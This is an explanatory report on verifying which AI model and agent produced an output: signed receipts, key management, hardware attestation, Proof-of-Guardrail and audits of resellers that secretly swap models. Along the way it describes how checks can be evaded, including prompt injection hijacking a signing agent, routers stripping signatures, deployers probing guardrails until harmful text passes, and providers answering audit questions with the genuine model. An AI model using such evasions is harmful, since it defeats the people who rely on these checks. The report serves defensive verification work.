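An agent can generate its own key pair and sign every message. If the agent bought and paid for two motors in October and places another order in December, the supplier can check that the same key signed both orders. The supplier may then give more credit because the first order was paid for.

The key proves only this continuity. The deployer may have replaced the model in November and kept the key, or someone may have copied the key to a second agent. If the agent can sign anything, an attacker who hijacks it by prompt injection gets correctly signed orders without stealing the key.

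Sending the public key along with the order doesn't prove who signed it, because an impostor can make a new key, sign the order with it and enclose its public half, and the signature will verify. *AID-1* (Watts, 2026), which proposes an identity system for AI, forbids checkers from trusting a key merely because it arrived inside the thing they are checking, and *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) has the same rule. The supplier needs another source to vouch for the key, such as the deployer, whose signature covers the "receipt_key" line, or the chip, if the key was created inside it.

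### From the model to the supplier

Models usually send their answers piece by piece, so a complete answer can be signed only at the end. In Sharif's scheme, the signature is the last event of the stream. Flores adds an earlier signature, sent before the first word, that covers everything except the text. The recipient can then reject a wrong provider or an unregistered model before displaying any of the answer.

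Guan links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form:

*c₀ = H(request digest)*

*cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ pieceᵢ))*

A signature on cᵢ covers the first i pieces, their order and their number. Suppose the agent's answer begins "Ten motors" and continues "provided they arrive by December 18". If the connection fails between the two, the supplier receives an order without its condition, but can tell from the missing final signature that the answer is incomplete. Flores wants software to report such an answer as incomplete rather than forged, because an ordinary dropped connection looks the same as tampering. Text that arrives after the final signature is more suspicious, and the recipient must reject it. An ordering system doesn't need to read an order as it is being written, so it can wait for the end.

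Tool calls are harder to cover because the model only writes an instruction, such as "place_order, quantity 10", and the agent's software carries it out. The receipt covers the instruction but not what the software did. Each tool call's result becomes part of the next request, so an agent that looks up stock, compares offers and places an order may collect a dozen receipts. They are all valid even if the stock tool returned the wrong number. The session log from Birkholz and colleagues has separate entries for a tool call and its result, with identifiers that link them, so an auditor can trace the order back to the stock figure.

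The agent's software may also convert the model's instruction into the supplier's order form, so the digest no longer matches. Guan proposes that each program that changes the text issue another receipt, containing the digests before and after the change and the name of the rule it applied. These receipts show which program made a change, but not whether the change was right. A gateway that turned an order for ten motors into one for a hundred could still sign a receipt describing the change as reformatting. Here it would be simpler to send the model's original instruction with the form, so that the supplier's software can compare the quantities.

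An intermediary can also delete a signature, which easily defeats the scheme if recipients accept unsigned answers as normal. Flores borrows a defence from email, where a domain's owner can publish a policy for messages that fail authentication. A model provider would announce in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, that it signs every answer, and recipients would then treat a missing signature as a failure. In Guan's scheme, the client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't supply one should return an error.

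Flores considers a router, a service that forwards requests to various models. Suppose a customer asks for model X and the router uses the cheaper model Y. If the router removes Y's signature, the customer notices that it is missing. If the router passes on Y's signature, the customer sees Y's name. The router can't forge X's signature without the key. The customer can detect the switch this way only if Y's provider is honest and X's provider has promised to sign every output.

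### When the model changes during a session

A session can begin with one model and end with another, even if nobody is cheating. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. If the developer has turned on fallback, Anthropic's server retries the request on another model.

The switch can happen partway through a streamed answer. The second model then continues from the text the first one wrote, although the opening event of the stream named only the first. A receipt that took its model name from that event would give the wrong model for the rest of the answer. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Anthropic reports this in the response, where one field names the model that answered and another lists every attempt. If both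 models wrote part of the order, an accurate receipt would have to name both.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards that weakened answers from its new model, Claude Fable 5, to prevent distillation (the use of one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic promised that suspect requests would instead visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. If the same weights produced the weakened answers, a signed receipt naming Fable 5 would have been accurate but would not have revealed the safeguards to the customer.

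A government order can also force a deployer to change models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Access returned on July 1, according to instructions for Claude published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A deployer whose purchasing agent used Fable 5 had to stop the agent or move it to another model on the evening of the order. A record of the agent's model written that morning would have been out of date by then, but a receipt for each answer would have shown the new model's name with the next order the agent placed.

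### Stolen keys and old receipts

Someone who steals a receipt key can run any model and sign its answers as Example-70B. Sharif limits the damage with three levels of keys. The root key lasts for years, stays in a dedicated security device, and signs the keys for model families. Those keys last for months and sign the keys used for individual answers, which last for days or weeks.

Flores distinguishes a retired key from a compromised one. Receipts signed before a key's retirement remain valid. If a key is compromised, all its receipts fail, whatever their date, because a thief can write any date into a receipt. The supplier's software checks a key's status in a signed register, which it must renew before expiry. Flores recommends an expiry time of one hour, so a supplier that renews on time will stop accepting a stolen key within about an hour of the register's being updated. Watts adds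 that the software must never accept a key whose status is unknown, since an attacker might block the lookup.

The rule for compromised keys lets a provider disown a receipt it regrets by reporting its key as stolen, and Flores concedes that outsiders can't tell a real theft from a false report. The supplier should therefore save the receipt, its own verdict and the register it used on the day of the order. An independent timestamping service could also sign the receipt's digest to show that the receipt existed before the alleged theft.

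Routinely replacing keys can also cause trouble. Sharif recommends leaving an old key on the public list for 30 days after it is replaced. The motor order is dated December 4 and payment is due on January 3. If the server changes its key on December 5, the old one disappears from the list around January 4, just as a dispute over an unpaid bill would begin. The provider keeps the old key in an archive, but a supplier with its own copy doesn't have to ask for it.

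### What the laboratories sign

The large laboratories do not offer such receipts for text. The blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all sign their models' outputs but had not done so. The sample responses in Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 name the model that answered but contain no signature over the answer, so a deployer could change the name before showing the response to the supplier.

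Anthropic's API returns a field called "signature" with the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the field holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer's software sends back unchanged with the next message for Anthropic to verify. According to an Anthropic support page, the API now returns an error for some accounts if someone has edited the messages before a block of reasoning. This protects Anthropic's own service against altered conversations. The supplier can't use the field as a receipt because Anthropic keeps the key, as McCanna notes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*.

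OpenAI's API also sends developers an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* examines. Google's Gemini API has "thought signatures" that serve a similar purpose. Neither lets an outsider verify who wrote an answer. Outsiders can check the source of some images, because OpenAI has attached signed C2PA statements to images from some of its models since 2024. Those statements don't cover a motor order, which is text.

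The computation needed for signatures can hardly explain why laboratories don't sign their answers. In Guan's prototype, checking a simple signed answer took a median of about half a millisecond, though on a single machine with a simulated model. A more plausible obstacle is that a laboratory that signed every answer would give its customers evidence for complaints about substituted models.

Smaller companies have gone further. Documentation from Phala, which runs models inside TEEs, describes a signed receipt containing digests of the request it received and the response it returned. A customer checks both digests against its own copies of the request and response, and checks that the signing key appears in the machine's attestation report. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each output so as to tie it to a model version and its training data.

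### Signed web requests and agent cards

Some agents already sign the requests they send to websites. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated web traffic, uses a general signing method called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). The signature typically covers the website's name, the address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys, the key's identifier, and when the signature was created and expires. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way, so a website can tell them from requests sent by a program that copied the agent's browser name.

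The method covers a message's content only if the signer puts a digest of the content in a header and signs that header, as Flores explains. If the purchasing agent's software skipped this step, a compromised proxy could change an order from ten motors to a hundred and the signature would remain valid. RFC 9421 does not specify how to identify the model that produced a message, and Web Bot Auth adds no field for it, so the signature identifies only the agent's operator.

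The Agent2Agent protocol lets the publisher of an agent card sign it. The signature covers the card's contents, such as the agent's name, provider, web address, skills and version number. The version number is the agent's, and the card has no standard field for the model. A publisher could mention the model in the description, which the signature would also cover. But the card is the same for every customer and every order, so it can't show which model wrote a particular order.

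## Having the hardware sign for the software it runs

A receipt for the motor order is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. A deployer that runs its own model server can change that program so that every receipt lists Example-70B, whichever model wrote the answer. *Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere detect the change by checking a report signed by the processor. The report includes a measurement of the program, which is different if the program has been altered.

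*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's signed log to an aircraft crew's logbook. Attestation is more like the flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The supplier can use both, because a processor's report doesn't show who authorised the order.

### From the factory to a signed report

The purchasing agent's record lists an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine (a computer made of software that shares a physical server with others). Intel's equivalent is TDX. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built programs, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Confidential virtual machines, which SEV-SNP and TDX provide, can run ordinary software.

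For the motor order, attestation takes six steps:

1. At the factory, the processor gets a secret that never leaves it, and it derives its signing key from that secret. Other makers do this differently. In Apple's devices, a security processor called the Secure Enclave generates the key itself, and Apple collects only the public half.
2. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the processor's public key.
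3. When the deployer starts the agent's virtual machine, the processor's security firmware measures the machine's initial contents.
4. The supplier sends a nonce.
5. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor and requests a report. The processor adds the measurement, its firmware version and the virtual machine's security settings, and signs all of it.
6. The verifier checks the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference value.

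One of the settings shows whether the server's owner may debug the virtual machine. If so, the owner can read the virtual machine's memory, and the verifier should reject the report even if the measurement is right.

The firmware version matters because firmware has bugs too. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a bug can make a device misreport its own state. AMD's signing key therefore depends on the firmware version, so a processor with old firmware can't sign as if it had the update.

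The measurement describes the virtual machine as it was when it loaded. If the purchasing agent's software loads at nine and an attacker hijacks the agent by prompt injection at noon, a new report will contain the same measurement as the morning's, because the injection doesn't change the software that was loaded.

A verifier can give a more detailed answer than pass or fail. The draft standard *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each aspect of a machine separately. The verifier can affirm an aspect, warn about it, declare it untrustworthy or make no statement. The supplier could ship on credit if the verifier affirms everything, and phone the buyer if the verifier warns that the firmware is out of date.

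### Where reference values come from

A 384-bit measurement is a string of 96 characters. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a software digest like this is meaningful only when backed by something real, such as an audit. Suppose an auditor has read the source code of the agent's server software and found no way for it to falsify receipts. The processor measured the compiled program, not the source code, so whoever compiled it could have added something the auditor never saw.

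*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, favours solving this problem with a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same bytes. The deployer publishes the program, the auditor compiles it again, and the two compare digests. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging. If a packaging tool writes the current time into one file, the digests will differ. Without a reproducible build, an auditor can analyse the compiled program directly, or an independent party can do the compiling.

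Many operators also enter their measurements in a *transparency log*, a public list where entries can be added but not deleted unnoticed. This stops a deployer from secretly running a special version for one customer, because that version's measurement would either appear in the log or fail the check. The log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

The purchasing agent's instructions are secret, so they can't be part of a program that strangers inspect. The usual solution is to measure a general program that contains no secrets and have it load the private parts afterwards. The measurement then covers the program that runs the model and issues receipts, but not the instructions, for which the supplier has only the salted digest in the disclosure record.

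### Covering one answer

The report still describes a machine and not an order. SEV-SNP and TDX reports each have a 64-byte field that the software inside the virtual machine can fill as it likes. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so it fits. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe filling a field of this kind with

*d = H(x, r)*

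where x is the input and r is the response.

The processor signs this field without interpreting it. The supplier can rely on d only because the measured program's code is public, so anyone can check that it computes d from the real input and response. A dishonest deployer could write a program that puts the digest of some other order in the field. That program would have a different measurement, so checking the field is useless unless the supplier also checks the measurement.

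Sokolov tried a similar scheme with a TPM. The TPM signed a report covering the digest of an agent's action record, a fresh nonce, and a register that held a stand-in for the model's measurement. The checking program accepted the genuine report. When Sokolov changed the stand-in to simulate a swapped model, the program found that the signature was valid but the register didn't match the reference value. It rejected an old report sent in reply to a new nonce, and a forged action record attached to a genuine report. The TPM was emulated in software, so the test shows that the scheme's logic works but not how well a physical chip protects its key.

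A new report for every answer takes time, about a tenth of a second in Jin and colleagues' system. A cheaper method is to create the receipt key inside the virtual machine and put the key's digest in the report:

*report data = H(receipt key ‖ nonce)*

The measured program then signs each answer with that key, so an agent that collects a dozen receipts for one order needs only one report to back them all. That report shows the supplier the state of the machine only at the start of the session, so for a 40,000-euro order the supplier might ask for a new report just before accepting.

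The same method works for encryption. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, built a prototype in which a laptop exchanges keys with an attested server before it sends a chat message. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that protecting the whole path took new work because nobody had published ready-made code for it. Google Cloud offers developers a kit for this, with one part for the client and one for the server.

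### Why the GPU needs its own report

A GPU is physically separate from the processor and has its own memory, which SEV-SNP doesn't encrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how data can leak over the connection between the two devices or through the GPU's debugging tools, such as memory dumps and performance counters. Connecting an attested processor to an ordinary GPU would therefore leave the model's calculations open to anyone who controls the server.

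NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs can attest to themselves. Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection. The prompt is readable inside the virtual machine and on the GPU but encrypted in between, so the server's own operating system passes it along without being able to read it.

Two genuine reports don't prove that the two chips work together. Suppose the deployer owns one H100 for show and runs the model on an older GPU with no protection. It forwards the supplier's nonce to the processor in one machine and the H100 in another, and gets two valid reports with the right nonce in both. To prevent this, the measured program in the virtual machine should accept only the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection, and include that GPU's report in its own:

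*report data = H(receipt key ‖ H(GPU report) ‖ nonce)*

The processor's signature now also covers the GPU's report. If the verifier understands AMD's evidence but not NVIDIA's, Voit and colleagues propose that it mark the GPU's part as unknown. The supplier should treat an unknown result the same as a missing GPU report.

Some accelerators can't produce their own attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a workaround in which the processor or the virtualisation software lets only the protected virtual machine use the accelerator. They say this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

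NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a way to make access to a model depend on attestation. The model's weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only after checking the server's attestation evidence. A server with the wrong software gets no key, so it can't run the model. This suits developers who want to run secret weights on other companies' machines, and it means someone with a financial interest examines the attestation reports.

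NVIDIA also lists what the arrangement leaves unprotected, including flaws in the application itself and network connections between applications. The Trusted Computing Group adds that a hostile server can sometimes infer what happens inside a TEE from side effects such as timing.

### What the reports reveal about the chips

Voit and colleagues distinguish five kinds of identity that evidence can expose. They specify which ones a confidential virtual machine must provide:

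| Identity | In the motor order | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | AMD | Yes |
| Chip hardware | The type of processor, with its firmware | Yes |
| Target environment | The build of the server software | Yes |
| Target developer | The organisation responsible for that build | No |
| Instance | This particular attesting environment | No |

The GPU's report serves a similar purpose. Its certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root key, and its measurements cover the GPU's firmware and driver. A verifier can use the report to determine the hardware model, the firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is off. A deployer can't pass off a cheap graphics card as an H100, because the card has no key that NVIDIA certified for an H100.

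Evidence can also identify a single chip, since each has its own certified key. The Trusted Computing Group says this helps cloud customers, who can check a serial number to confirm that they got the physical machine they were promised. For the manufacturer, though, the number is a privacy problem. The deployer gives each supplier a different identifier for the agent, but every supplier would see the same chip number, which could help them link their orders. To avoid this, a verifier can check the number and leave it out of the result it passes on. Neither the number nor the rest of the report shows which building the chip is in.

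### Models that need many chips

The purchasing agent's record lists one H100, which can't be right. Example-70B has 70 billion weights, and if the published files use two bytes for each, they take up 140 gigabytes. The usual H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A quantized copy might fit, but its digest would differ from the one in the record. The supplier could spot this contradiction with a pocket calculator. The deployer corrects the entry to two GPUs and adds the reports:

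```
"session": {
  "chip": "AMD processor with SEV-SNP, 2 NVIDIA H100 GPUs",
  "measurement": "sha384:...",
  "processor_report": "...",
  "gpu_reports": ["...", "..."],
  "attestation_nonce": "..."
}
```

The report data now includes a digest for each GPU's report. The two GPUs also exchange intermediate results over the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their analysis and treat the accelerator as a single device. NVIDIA added encryption to the direct links between GPUs with Blackwell, so a model split across older H100s depends more on nobody tapping the connections inside the server.

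A large service may spread one request over many machines, and sending the supplier a report from every chip would be impractical. Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on personal data, uses a chain instead. The user's device checks the first server, which connects only to servers that have passed attestation, and those servers do the same, down to the machines that run the model. The user checks one report and relies on the attested software to check the other servers. A mistake in one server's checks would affect every server after it in the chain.

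False alarms are also a bigger problem in large systems. If a healthy chip wrongly failed one check in 1,000, checking every chip in a server with two GPUs would produce a false alarm about 0.2 percent of the time. Checking every chip in a 1,000-chip system would produce at least one 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The Trusted Computing Group notes that AI supercomputers need almost every component to work, and that one bad signal can rule out hardware worth millions. An operator that sees frequent false alarms will be tempted to loosen the checks.

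### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues, at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, built the scheme around a working agent. A *guardrail* is a program that checks what an agent receives, does or writes, and blocks whatever breaks its rules. A deployer can easily advertise one and then switch it off to save time. The researchers wanted users to be able to confirm that a published guardrail ran, without seeing the deployer's private agent.

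They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. The enclave's measured software contains the guardrail and a small relay. OpenClaw can reach a language model only through this relay, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The deployer's agent loads afterwards as a secret input, so the measurement doesn't cover it. For each answer, the enclave can issue a report with the measurement and the digest d.

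The team simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The check caught every case. Sound digests and signatures guarantee this result, so it mainly confirms that the team's software performs the checks. The team did not test attacks on Amazon's hardware or attempts by the agent to break out of the guardrail from inside.

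The enclave slowed everything down by roughly a quarter to two fifths:

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering questions from ToxicChat | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering questions from FacTool-KBQA | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average of 34 percent, although these four figures average 30. The researchers attribute the delay to encryption and to the relays that carry network traffic in and out. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. Response times varied widely (2,828 ± 1,663 milliseconds), so repeating the test could give rather different percentages.

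The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the 1.04 cents for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The guardrail needs a larger machine because Nitro keeps all of its software in memory. The difference comes to about 130 dollars a month, which is trivial for an agent that places 40,000 euro orders, and a deployer that already rents a large server would pay little extra.

The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. Loki, which looks up claims on the web, caught 81 percent of the false statements. A malicious deployer can also study the published guardrail and test messages against it until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along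 with misleading advice, and they warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

A spending limit is easier to enforce than a rule like "no unsafe content". If the purchasing agent's guardrail blocked every order above 50,000 euros, it would not depend on a difficult judgment, and the supplier could conclude from a proof that it ran that any such order had been blocked. But the agent's private part must not be able to bypass the guardrail by running its own commands inside the enclave. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the deployer load only text, such as prompts, after the measurement.

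GPT-5.1, which wrote the answers, and Llama Guard 3, which judged their safety, both ran on outside servers behind APIs. The hardware's signature covered the wrapper that sent the requests, but not the models or their servers. The wrapper can check an API's certificate, and its public code shows which model it requests. This gives users better evidence than the deployer's word that a request went to the genuine service, but they still have to trust that service about which model replied.

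In the Telegram demonstration, the attestation report covers the agent's response but not the user's question. The user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The omission would matter more in purchasing. If the agent's attested reply were "We accept your offer", a dishonest supplier could pair it with an offer at a higher price. The agent's message also includes the line "tee_verified: true", but any program can output that text, so the user has to request the full report and check it.

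### What encryption costs on a GPU

The Nitro figures don't apply to a model running on an attested GPU, because the enclave had no GPU. In NVIDIA's design, most of the extra work is encrypting and decrypting data that crosses the connection between the processor and the GPU. Loading Example-70B moves 140 gigabytes across that connection, but an order and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text. The slowdown should therefore be largest at start-up and for many short requests, and smaller when the GPU spends a long time calculating.

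Google claims a "near-zero performance penalty" for the TPU 8tx, its first AI accelerator system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. In that system, an AMD processor checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has yet to publish important security details and that the prices and launch date are unknown. The performance claim is hard to judge until customers can run their own tests.

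A zero-knowledge proof, the purely mathematical alternative, can show without relying on any chip maker that a particular model produced an output, but MIRI estimates that this is several orders of magnitude slower. If it were 1,000 times slower, an answer that now takes three seconds would take 50 minutes.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known attested AI services protect their users. A user's device checks the server before sending it any data, but a supplier that received an order written by an AI on that server would get no attestation report. The services still show how much an outsider can verify when a company makes the effort.

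Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it. Apple inspects the server again at the data center, with an outside observer watching, and then issues a certificate for the server's keys. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public transparency log.

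Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update is available. Until then, phones may trust software that no outsider has examined. Researchers can then download the release, start it in a virtual machine on a Mac and check the log for consistency, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

Users can't check whether a certified key is actually inside one of Apple's servers. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, objects that users get only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and issues the certificates, so it could in principle certify a fake server. Apple has since commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares servers for the service. That helps, but an audit covers a past period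 and can't show the present state of a server, as a report with a fresh nonce does.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to steal user data. Someone who obtained one vendor's signing key would still lack the other's. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. This partly answers Trail of Bits, since Apple no longer makes every chip that signs, although it still decides which software its phones accept. The full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer.

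### Google's and Anthropic's designs

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD-based TEEs for ordinary processing and a hardened platform for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says this platform is comparable to a typical TEE. In the November 2025 version, Google published the digests of its server programs, and an outside auditor reviewed the design. But Google's own systems checked the servers' attestations against internal reference values and then issued the keys that users' devices recognised. Outsiders therefore had to trust Google that the running servers matched the published digests. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

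*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), also introduces a memory that persists between sessions, with the decryption keys held only on users' devices. Such a memory can change how an assistant behaves without changing the measurement of its software.

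Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design for running Claude. Most of the server software is untrusted and can change often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts prompts and weights, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the answers. The loader runs only programs signed by a build system that requires review by several engineers. A TPM measures how the loader's virtual machine started, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement matches the expected value.

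Not every accelerator Anthropic might use supports confidential computing, so the design relies on the cloud companies for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic described the work as early research, not a customer feature, so outsiders could read the design but had no running server to check. The work also includes the idea that other organisations could examine the loader's code and run their own key servers, which would give outsiders a way to check the software. If the manufacturer's prompts needed a key from such an organisation, Anthropic couldn't decrypt them on a server running unapproved software.

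Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already has an outside organisation check the evidence. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, its encrypted service runs models in confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, and Intel Trust Authority is the verifier. The verifier is independent of Cohere, but when the processor is made by Intel, Intel checks the report from its own chip.

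## Showing which model produced an output

A deployer can name a model in good faith and still be wrong. Many deployers buy model answers from resellers, which offer a range of models through one connection, often for less than the developers charge. The deployer pays for a well-known model, but the reseller chooses which model answers and returns only text. The reseller can save money by quietly sending requests to a cheaper model.

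### Cheap models under famous names

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that serve countries where the developers don't sell and that don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They audited three services in detail, testing eight models on each. They used LLMmap to identify the models. This program sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models.

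Eleven of the 24 model offers seemed to run a different model from the one advertised. Two services advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers were closest to those of Qwen2.5-7B.

Eleven is probably too high. In four of the cases the closest match was a more expensive model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which no reseller would supply to save money. On test servers that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3 percent of honest cases. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, got false alarms from LLMmap on five of 16 genuine services, and at that rate seven or eight of 24 honest offers would have failed. (They have developed a competing test, so they have an interest in LLMmap doing badly.)

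Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have served the model they named, and Zhang and colleagues could not determine why the answers were so much worse.

Fang and colleagues used their own test to check 28 offers on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of them by a narrow margin. Resellers had sold six of the seven as Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed on five platforms and the higher-priced version on one, as one would expect if resellers were cutting costs.

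*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched the reference version's tool-calling behaviour by only 61 to 72 percent. The cause could be a bug rather than fraud, but a purchasing agent that calls the wrong tool does the same damage either way.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a customer could catch a dishonest provider. The hypothetical provider serves a quantized copy of the model, mixes in a cheap model's answers at random, answers recognisable test questions with the real model, and withholds technical data that would help an auditor.

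The customer mostly could not tell when the provider had substituted an 8-bit copy for the original model. The researchers trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers identified the version correctly only 48.7 to 51.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time. Test scores were also too close to reveal the substitution. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. A statistical comparison of answers had some success with larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

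### Measuring the weights as they load

The processor's measurement covers the program that runs Example-70B, but the 140 gigabytes of weights arrive later, as data. The program has to compute their digest itself. Its publisher can write the expected digest into the code, so that the program refuses to start with any other weights. Changing the model then means changing the program, which changes the measurement. Alternatively, the program can accept any weights and report what it loaded:

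*report data = H(receipt key ‖ H(GPU reports) ‖ weights digest ‖ nonce)*

The program must load the weights into protected memory, then hash and run that same copy. If it read the disk once to compute the hash and again to load the model, the server's owner could swap the files in between.

At two gigabytes per second, hashing the weights takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable for a server that then runs for weeks. For larger models, Sharif proposes a digest for each layer and a Merkle tree over the layers. Several processor cores can then share the work, and an auditor who finds a mismatch can tell which layer changed. The purchasing agent's record gains one line:

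```
"session": {
  "loaded_weights_digest": "sha256:..."
}
```

Example-70B is an open model, so the supplier can compare this digest with that of the published files. A match identifies the exact weights, and anyone can run their own tests on the same files. The match alone shows only that the digest in the record belongs to Example-70B. The attested program connects the order to those weights by also signing the order's receipt.

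If the weights are secret, the supplier can compare 64-character digests to tell that December's order came from the same weights as October's, but only the developer can identify the model. The supplier therefore depends on the digests that the developer signs for each release. A laboratory that has tested the weights could also sign a statement about their digest.

This route has no statistical error rate, because digests either match or don't, but it depends on the chip and the program having no flaws that an attacker can exploit. The protections slow the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on one H100, and the protected server produced 3 percent less text per second than the unprotected one with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15 percent less with a single request. If the attested program only forwards requests to an outside API, as in Proof-of-Guardrail,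 it can't hash the weights because it never loads them.

### Weights that only an approved machine can unlock

A developer that lets customers run its secret weights on their servers can withhold the decryption key until attestation succeeds, as in NVIDIA's design. In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* described an early open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the encrypted weights and lists the measurements of the server programs that may use them. The developer and a custodian, who runs the service that hands out the decryption key, both sign it.

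The server answers the custodian's nonce with an attestation that includes a newly generated public key. If the measurement is on the list, the custodian uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Someone who relays another machine's attestation therefore can't read the decryption key. The server must renew its permission regularly or stop and erase the decryption key.

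In the published demonstration, the custodian's software released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The demonstration used made-up attestations and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but no hardware. The foundation also notes that approval doesn't make a program safe. An approved program with a function that exports the weights can still export them.

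The manifest protects the developer more than the supplier. A deployer that wants to cheat doesn't need the key, because it can run another model. The supplier benefits only if the approved program also signs receipts. The program's attestation then shows that the receipt key belongs to software the developer approved for this model.

### Comparing many answers

Without attested hardware, an auditor can still question a model repeatedly and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking the model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

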